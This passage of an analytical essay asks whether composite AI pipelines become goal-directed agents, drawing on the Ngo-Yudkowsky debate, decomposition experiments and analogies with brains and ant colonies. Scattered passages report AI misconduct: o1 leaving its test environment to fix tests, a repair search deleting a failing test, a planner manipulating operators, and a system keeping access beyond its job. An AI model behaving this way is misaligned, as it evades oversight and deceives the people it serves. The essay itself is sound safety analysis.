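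Gwern's answer is that the driver soon becomes the slowest part of the system. If a fraction $f$ of the work is automated and the automated part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Suppose software makes trades and a person checks each one, and the checking takes half of the total time. Making the software 10 times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and no improvement to the software can more than double the overall speed. Removing the person removes that limit. People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first the human players chose most of the moves. By about 2007, he writes, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

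He adds that customers want outcomes and not advice. Nobody wants directions for their own sake, only to arrive.

This is good evidence that companies will try to build agents, and it applies to composites as well as to single models. But it is about what people will do on purpose, so it is little help in predicting whether a composite that nobody intended to be an agent will become one. Gwern notes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the process.

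Gwern's second argument, which is closer to Yudkowsky's, is that agents will also be better at understanding things, because a system that can act can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run. He thinks that an agent with enough data should do at least as well as a tool, since it can always refrain from acting. That reasoning compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and doesn't guarantee that training will find either. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include the attention mechanism inside a neural network, which selects the parts of an input that should get more computation. A translation model that gives more weight to the verb is acting in that sense, but it is hardly pursuing a goal.

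### Search in a step, search across steps and a lasting goal

Suppose the software-repair pipeline receives a kind of bug nobody has seen before. The planning call may generate five fixes, predict what each would do and recommend the best. That search happens within one bounded step and ends when the call returns its plan.

The pipeline can also search even if no single call does. One call proposes fixes, another predicts the effect of each, a third scores the predictions, and ordinary code picks the fix with the highest score. A judge could reward each call's narrow answer on its own merits, but together the calls and the code compute an approximation of $x^*$.

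If the pipeline as a whole had a lasting goal, it would keep acting towards that goal after a job ended or its instructions changed, perhaps by leaving itself notes or keeping access it no longer needed.

A composite that regularly solves new problems whose good solutions are rare almost certainly searches, either within its steps or across them. No recipe exists for such problems, so something has to tell the good solutions from the bad ones. While the composite works on one, it is also an agent by the predictive definition, as a chess program is during a game. Strict per-step oversight doesn't prevent this, because none of the calls needs a reward that depends on the final outcome. A composite can therefore be an agent without whole-system selection.

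When a composite system searches for a solution by using one model call to score candidates, its goal is the standard that call applies. If a developer wrote that standard, people can read and change it. A search inside a single call is harder to inspect because its standard may exist only in the model's weights. In either case, the ability to solve the problem doesn't give the system a goal that lasts after the job ends.

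Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to this distinction when Ngo proposed a planner that solves problems about situations it isn't in. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was possible and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he thought that giving it the real world as its "hypothetical" situation would make a dangerous system, without any change to the planner itself. Nate Soares, who was moderating, said some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but said it was a single line of code.

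He is right that the step is small, so the surrounding software matters. A lasting goal could come from a standing instruction and a loop that keeps calling the planner, both of which an inspector can look for. It could also come from the plan itself. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, points out that a tool asked for the best way to use its owner's resources may include itself among those resources. The best plan might then be to run the AI as an agent, in which case a one-minute search could produce a system that runs for much longer.

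A composite without a lasting goal can still do harm. For example, if it is searching for a way to repair code, the highest-scoring repair might delete the failing test. Ngo suggested that training might lead a capable planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system able to design advanced nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. If he is right, proving that a composite has no lasting goal would not prove that its plans are safe to follow.

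*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a later version of the argument, based on training rather than tasks. It argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so outcome-based training could explain the example at least as well as capability alone.

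### A million steps with a known recipe

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested how far extreme decomposition can go. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution has

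$$2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$$

moves, and one mistake counts as failure. In earlier tests by other researchers, single models that had to produce the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks and then failed almost completely.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. For each move, the software collected answers until one had come up three more times than any other. It threw away answers badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text), because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

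If each answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The researchers observed an error rate of about one in a thousand. At that rate, a small lead makes a very large difference over a million moves.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no wrong move in the whole task |
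|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was not quite true. One unusually difficult move took 18 rounds of voting. But the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The paper also calculates that asking for $m$ moves per call multiplies the cost by roughly $1/p^{m-1}$, because whole sequences seldom match exactly. At the same error rate, 10,000 moves per call would cost about 22,000 times as much. For this kind of work, narrow services are therefore far cheaper than a more unified system, contrary to what Ngo's and Gwern's arguments suggest.

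The test's weakness is that every call received a recipe. A standard recipe for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right (returning from the last peg to the first) and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. Nobody who follows it has to look ahead or even know what the finished puzzle looks like, because a mathematician did the search long ago.

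Such a system bears little resemblance to an animal looking for food, because it would rarely reach the solution from a different starting point. The disks have $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, legal arrangements, and the standard solution passes through $2^{20}$ of them. The recipe can be run backwards in only one way, so no other route joins the standard one. Workers who followed the recipe strictly would therefore reach the solution from at most 0.03% of legal arrangements. They fail Yudkowsky's test for search by consequences, which a person passes by finding food in one environment and then finding it again in another.

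The experiment therefore refutes the idea that a long task must involve search, but it doesn't test the claim about hard tasks. Meyerson and colleagues make the same distinction. They tested execution and left insight, by which they mean coming up with the strategy, for later work. In a preliminary experiment, they had models divide a problem themselves, vote on the proposed divisions, and solve the pieces. The results were promising, but the problem was multiplying large numbers, and schools already teach a way to break that into smaller steps.

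A fair test of Yudkowsky's challenge would use problems whose solution nobody has put in the prompt, and workers too limited to solve them alone. Moonshot's agent swarm meets the first condition, since nobody writes out in advance how to split each web-research question, but it fails the second because its sub-agents are capable models. Moonshot also trained the orchestrator on the results of whole tasks, so the swarm's success cannot show what decomposition achieves without selection on the whole system's performance.

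### Ten models and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked when a group of models becomes more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The models could not communicate, did not know how many others there were, and learned after each round only whether the total was too high or too low.

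The game is difficult if every player adjusts in the same way. Suppose the target is 50 and the total is 80. If all ten players lower their guesses by 5, the total falls to 30. If they all then raise their guesses by 5, it returns to 80. If only one player adjusts, the total falls by 5 at a time until it reaches 50. Human groups can solve the game by settling into different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of models in each of three conditions. In the first, the models received only the rules. In the second, each model also received a persona with an occupation, personality and values. In the third, the models received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

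To look for group-level structure, Riedl compared how well the group's total error predicted its next total error with how well the individual guesses did:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is player $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I$ is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the group's next state depends only on whether their choices differ. Knowing one choice doesn't help predict the next state, but knowing both is enough to predict it exactly, so $S$ can be 1 bit.

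Riedl found a positive value in all three conditions after correcting for bias. Only about 3.5% of single groups passed the usual 5% significance test, no more than chance would produce, but a test that combined all the groups was highly significant. The conditions differed more clearly on a measure of how well three players' guesses together predicted the group's next error. This measure was close to zero with the rules alone and with personas, and clearly positive only when the models had been told to think about the others. Those groups also developed the most stable differences between players.

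Yet the share of groups that found the number did not differ significantly between the conditions. Groups with about the same measured ability therefore had quite different internal organisation, which counts against inferring one from the other. This is only one simple game, however, and it may have missed a small difference in ability. Capability did matter in another way, as Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, mostly failed to escape the back-and-forth. Riedl attributes this to its weaker ability to reason about others.

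The coordination Riedl measured is not the same as agency. He notes that very simple systems, such as models of how a contagion spreads, can have the same kind of structure. Every player's instructions also included the goal from the start, so the experiment could not show a group acquiring a goal that its members lacked. The same limitation applies outside the laboratory. OpenAI concluded that a large group of its agents had probably attacked the company Hugging Face together in July 2026, but the members of that group were already agents.

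### Why assembling the parts may not be enough

Some neuroscientists doubt that combining capable parts is enough to make an agent. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay in a neuroscience magazine, argues that simply combining modules for perception, planning and action can't be expected to produce robust goal-directed behaviour. A mouse that raids a pantry day after day has to balance food against danger, rest and much else. The essay suggests that understanding how these competing objectives work together may be harder than identifying the modules.

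It supports this with the history of computer vision. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in the visual cortex form a hierarchy, with some responding to edges and others combining information over a wider area. Engineers used this as a plan, building separate programs to detect edges, infer shape from shading and estimate motion, which they intended to join into a machine that could see. For decades the results were brittle, and a change of lighting or a partly hidden object could make them fail.

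The argument rests on an analogy, not an experiment on agents, and the essay's negative assessment of language-model agents dates from an earlier stage of their development. The essay is also about robust behaviour over long periods. A composite might behave much less robustly than a mouse over such periods and still pursue one harmful goal competently for an afternoon. But the history counts against the assumption that a goal appears by itself once the parts are good enough.

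Computer vision became reliable when researchers stopped combining hand-designed parts and instead trained large networks on the final task, as Ngo's remarks about learned modules would suggest. If agency develops the same way, the composites that pursue goals most robustly will be those trained as wholes, which would give developers a reason to train them that way.

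## Which cases to compare composite AI systems with

Computer vision, brains, companies and ordinary software are all precedents for a composite AI system. A forecaster's estimate of the probability that such a system will be an agent depends heavily on which of these precedents they treat as relevant. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone estimates the probability for a new case.

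The software-repair pipeline, for example, is a computer program, and very few computer programs are agents. It also solves unfamiliar problems described in ordinary language, which until recently only people could do. Members of a narrower class, such as pipelines of the same design, resemble it more closely, but there are fewer of them. The narrowest class contains only the pipeline itself, and nobody yet knows whether it is an agent.

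The reference class problem arises for the theory that a probability is a frequency within some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also arises for rival theories of probability. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this to credences, or degrees of belief. Someone who calls a probability a degree of belief still has to decide which facts should constrain it.

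An insurer can tolerate the reference class problem because it makes thousands of predictions and can check them against results. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for a forecaster who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. These tools can't yet be applied to composite AI systems because nobody has a list of thousands of such systems labelled "agent" or "not an agent".

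The comparison with brains is therefore closer to an analogy than to a statistical forecast. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, because the sample can be small and the similarities weak. He does not object to analogies, but he thinks people often give weaker methods the credit that forecasting from real reference classes has earned. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected past cases that might bear on the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI. He acknowledged that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented and that some of the cases might be only analogies.

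### All known agents are made of non-agents

Every known agent is made of non-agents if we divide it finely enough, down to molecules if necessary. This doesn't show that composites of non-agents tend to be agents, just as the fact that every lottery winner bought a ticket doesn't show that tickets tend to win.

Let $A$ mean that something is an agent and $N$ that it consists of non-agents. The observation is that $P(N \mid A) = 1$. The probability claim is about $P(A \mid N)$, and Bayes' theorem connects the two:

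$$P(A \mid N) = \frac{P(N \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(N)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(N)}.$$

Stones, clouds and teaspoons also consist of non-agents, so $P(N)$ is close to 1 as well. That makes $P(A \mid N)$ almost the same as $P(A)$, the share of all things that are agents, so learning that something consists of non-agents barely changes the estimate that it is an agent. Examining only agents doesn't show how common they are among composites, because every agent examined would consist of non-agents whether ten composites in a million were agents or 900,000 were.

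People bring up brains in this discussion because brains are agents. Hardly anyone mentions the liver, which is also made of cells and also evolved because it helped whole animals survive. Others choose clocks and rivers because they are not agents. Since people pick these examples according to whether they are agents, the examples cannot show how common agency is among composite systems.

Choosing cases by their outcome can still help to identify causes. In a case-control study, medical researchers pick people who have a disease and compare them with people who don't. Suppose 60 of 100 patients smoked but only 20 of 100 healthy people did. The odds of having smoked are then 60/40 among the patients and 20/80 among the healthy people, a ratio of 6. This suggests that smoking may be a cause, though it doesn't show how common the disease is, because the researchers decided how many patients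 to include. Comparing brains with things that are not agents might likewise show which features of brains are associated with agency.

### What makes an analogy good

John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they share a further one is 0.9 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, 2013). But nobody can say how to count properties. An artificial neural network resembles a brain in having many simple units, connections of different strengths, and learning that changes those strengths. These could count as three similarities or one. People who favour the analogy will also list more similarities than people who oppose it.

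Some similarities even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because cold makes life harder.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for a good scientific analogy:

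- The two things must have observable similarities.
- The shared features must be causally related to the further feature that the argument infers.
- The two things must not be known to differ in any essential property or causal relation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these requirements too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as crooked motion and the ability to melt metals. Pointed rods were known to attract electricity. Franklin knew of no causal link between this and any of the twelve properties, but he inferred that rods might attract lightning too and proposed an experiment. The encyclopedia also notes that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. The fact that brains are wet and computers are dry might matter in an argument about pain, but it hardly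 matters in one about whether a goal predicts behaviour.

Paul Bartha's later account has two conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature in the known case. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to block it. Bartha does not offer these conditions as a mechanical test, and Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal rule covers analogies.

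The argument from neurons fails Bartha's condition about connection if the only feature that brains and composite AI systems share is being made of non-agents. That feature doesn't make brains agents, since teaspoons have it too and aren't agents. A defender can repair the argument by naming a feature of brains that helps produce agency. The two main candidates are selection on whole organisms and general capability, and the choice between them determines which differences are critical. Strict per-step oversight is a critical difference if selection is responsible, because it removes the connection, but if capability is responsible, it matters only to the extent that it makes the system less capable.

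Analogies also differ in how much they are meant to prove. In 1785, Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis like the Earth, and concluded only that it was not unreasonable to think they might have inhabitants. Such an argument gives a reason to investigate, and the comparison with brains easily does this for composite AI, but assigning a probability takes much more.

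### Six cases

A fair comparison should include things that are agents, things that are not, and some doubtful cases. The table lists six cases, of which compilers and power grids are the closest to ordinary engineering. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run.

| Case | Are the parts agents? | Does selection for performance act on the whole? | How general is its ability? | Is it useful to treat it as an agent? |
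|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain | Usually thought not | Yes, strongly | Broad in many species | Yes |
| Ant colony | Partly | Yes, strongly | Moderate | Often |
| Firm | Yes | Yes, but less directly | Broad | Often |
| Market | Yes | Weakly | Broad in what people trade, narrow in what it does | Sometimes |
| Compiler | No | Yes, during development | Narrow | Rarely |
| Power grid | Mostly not | Weakly | Narrow | Rarely |

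Brains are the least doubtful case of an agent, although Dennett's idea that neurons compete makes the entry about their parts uncertain. Biologists have studied ant colonies in some detail. The entries for the other four cases are judgements, and a reasonable person could dispute several of them.

#### Ant colonies

The entomologist William Morton Wheeler called insect colonies superorganisms and compared their members to the cells of a body. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes his view that a colony has no detectable purpose except to maintain itself until it can produce more colonies. Selection does act on colonies. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, describes her study of about 300 harvester ant colonies, which researchers have counted since 1985. Her team used genetic markers to work out how many new colonies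 each colony's daughters had founded.

A harvester ant is more likely to go out for seeds if it keeps meeting ants that have returned with some. Foragers return sooner when food is plentiful, so the colony adjusts its effort even though no ant knows how much food there is. Colonies differ in how strongly they respond, and offspring colonies tended to cut back on the same days as their parents. In a long drought, colonies that foraged less in hot, dry weather were more likely to have offspring colonies. Natural selection was therefore acting on a behaviour of the whole colony, which depends on how its ants respond to one another. The study traced descent only through queens, and Gordon does not know how saving water led to more offspring.

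It is less clear whether treating a colony as an agent is useful. In *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015) imitated predators by removing ants from colonies that were looking for a new nest. Colonies evacuated the nest when the researchers took ants from inside it, but withdrew into the nest when they took ants from the edge of the area that scouts were exploring. An observer could have predicted both responses by assuming that the colony was trying to avoid a predator, or by assuming that it had two fixed reactions to two kinds of loss.

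The way colonies choose between options has a closer parallel in neurons. In *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) studied a mechanism in which each unit answers only yes or no, and units differ in how much quality they require for a yes. Suppose ten ants have thresholds from 1 to 10. A site of quality 7 gets seven yeses and a site of quality 4 gets four, so a majority decision favours the better site although no ant has compared the two. The researchers found that colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* preferred the better of two options and that their workers' thresholds varied as this mechanism requires.

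But individual ants can do more than answer yes or no. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* reports that workers of another species can compare nest sites directly. It also cautions that workers did not evolve to maximise only their own fitness, and that they rarely make decisions alone. The table therefore describes ants as only partly agents. In this respect a colony is more like a swarm of language models than a brain, since each model can already pursue the goals it is given.

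Another parallel with brains is so far only a prediction. In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (2018), Reina, Bose and colleagues simulated a honeybee swarm choosing a nest and found that it obeyed Weber's law, which also describes human perception. The law states that the smallest difference a chooser can reliably detect is a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is a tenth, a swarm can distinguish sites that differ by 1 when their average quality is 10, but they must differ by 2 when the average is 20. The researchers note that their result needs testing on real bees and that an earlier study of rock ants did not find the law. Even if confirmed, the result would be little evidence of agency, since single-celled organisms can follow the same law.

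#### Firms and markets

A firm is easy to treat as an agent. For example, an airline that wants profit will probably close a route that few people fly. *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) lists countries alongside cats as things that are easier to predict if we treat them as having beliefs and desires, and the same reasoning applies to companies. But the airline's managers want profit too, or their shareholders make them act as if they did, so the managers' goals may explain the closure just as well. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about 1,000 people communicate too little to share complex values, and so mainly pursue their own survival. If that is right, a large firm could have a goal that few of its employees care about, but the notes support the idea with only a rough argument and a few examples.

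Selection on firms is also weaker than selection on colonies. Unprofitable firms close, but successful ones don't produce offspring that reliably resemble them, and managers redesign firms on purpose. According to *Decision Rules and Group Rationality*, animal groups get quick, clear feedback on choices that often affect their survival, while human groups get feedback that is slow and often ambiguous. A firm may therefore never learn which of its habits made it successful.

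Economists can sometimes predict a market's outcome by imagining a single planner who maximizes the total gains from trade, because competitive trading also maximizes them under ideal conditions. The prediction fails when one seller controls the supply or when production causes pollution that nobody pays for. Outside the ideal conditions, predicting what the traders will do usually works better.

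Another weakness of firms and markets as comparisons is that their parts are people, so they can show how agents combine but not how an agent arises from non-agents.

#### Compilers and power grids

Compilers are arguably subject to some whole-system selection. Developers run the whole compiler on large collections of test code and keep changes that make the compiled programs faster. Some compilers also search through alternative instruction sequences for a fast one. During that search, the goal of speed helps us predict the output, much as the goal of winning helps us predict a chess program's moves. For the rest of the compiler's work, the input code and the translation rules are enough to predict the output.

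In a power grid, automatic controls keep the frequency of the current near 50 or 60 cycles per second. Assuming that the grid "wants" a steady frequency correctly predicts that generators will produce more when demand rises. But these controls act like a large thermostat, and people in control rooms make the difficult decisions. Engineers change grids after blackouts, but few grids exist, and a successful one does not leave copies of itself.

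### A weighted estimate

Suppose a forecaster sorts past cases by whether strong selection acted on the whole. The following figures are invented. Systems with such selection are agents with probability 0.9, and other composites are agents with probability 0.05. If $w$ is the probability that a new system belongs with the whole-selected ones, then the probability that it is an agent is

$$p = 0.9\,w + 0.05\,(1 - w).$$

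| Weight $w$ on the whole-selected class | Calculation | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.18 + 0.04$ | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | $0.72 + 0.01$ | 0.73 |

Two forecasters can therefore accept the same rates and still reach answers that differ by more than a factor of three. The rates matter less, so the dispute about brains is mostly about the weight. If the rate for whole-selected systems is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the two answers fall only to 0.18 and 0.57.

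Kokotajlo criticises forecasters who combine several methods and weight them by intuition. He says neither the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock nor the results of forecasting tournaments support this practice. The same criticism applies to the calculation if intuition alone determines $w$. A system's development record can help determine $w$, since it shows how strongly the results of whole tasks shaped the system.

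The formula also assumes that every system either belongs to the whole-selected class or does not, but real systems have undergone selection to different degrees. A system that has undergone half as much selection as a typical member of the class should not automatically get a weight of 0.5. If agency appears only above some threshold of selection, a system halfway to it may be no more likely to be an agent than one with no selection.

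Forecasters may disagree more deeply about how to sort the cases. Someone who thinks general capability produces agency would divide past cases into broadly capable and narrow ones, and $w$ would be the probability that the new system belongs with the broadly capable ones. For a very capable pipeline under strict per-step oversight, a forecaster who sorts by selection might set $w$ at 0.2, while one who sorts by capability might set it at 0.8. They could agree on every fact about how the pipeline was built and still put the chance that it is an agent at 0.22 and 0.73, respectively.

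### Selection or capability as the cause

If selection acting on a whole system produces agency, then brains are an informative comparison for a system trained on outcomes but a misleading one for a strictly overseen system. The best argument for this view of agency is that it explains how parts without goals of their own, such as neurons, come to serve a goal.

If general capability produces agency, brains remain the best comparison for any broadly capable composite, however its developers trained it. Compilers would then be a misleading comparison, because they show only that a system can do a narrow job without having a goal. The best argument for this view is Yudkowsky's point that solving hard, unfamiliar problems requires searching through possible actions based on their consequences. This applies as much to a composite under strict oversight as to a brain.

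We can't tell from the known cases which reading is right, because two features occur together in them. Brains are both broadly capable and strongly selected as wholes, and ant colonies and firms have both features to a lesser degree. Similarly, if every smoker in a case-control study also drank and nobody else did, researchers couldn't tell which habit might have caused the disease.

Trees, livers and compilers have undergone selection as wholes without being broadly capable. Attributing a goal to them adds little to predictions of most of what they do, so selection alone isn't enough to make a goal useful for prediction. Broad capability may be enough by itself, or a system may need both. To find out which, researchers would need a broadly capable system that had never undergone selection as a whole, and no clear example exists.

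Markets come closest among the six, since people use them to allocate almost anything and selection on whole markets is weak. But a market doesn't solve problems the way a brain does, and its parts are agents. A language model trained only to predict text is another candidate, because it has broad abilities and nobody rewarded it for the results of its actions. But it learned from the writing of people, who have goals, so its behaviour can't show what capability would produce without that influence.

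The overlap between the features is probably not a coincidence. A large brain uses a great deal of energy, so evolution is unlikely to maintain one unless its abilities help the whole animal. Engineers, too, have often obtained broad ability by training whole networks on a final task. Selection may therefore produce agency only by first producing capability:

$$\text{selection} \rightarrow \text{capability} \rightarrow \text{agency}.$$

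If so, a composite that became equally capable in another way would be just as likely to be an agent, and strict oversight would not help. But selection may also act directly, by fitting the parts to a particular goal. In that case, a designer who made the composite capable without selection would remove one cause of agency.

The right comparison may also depend on the kind of agency, since solving a hard problem requires search but not a goal that lasts after the problem is solved. Animals have lasting goals, such as finding food every day for years, because those that lacked them left few descendants. So a brain may be a reasonable comparison for predicting how a capable, strictly overseen pipeline will tackle a difficult bug, but not for predicting whether it will keep pursuing a goal after the bug is fixed.
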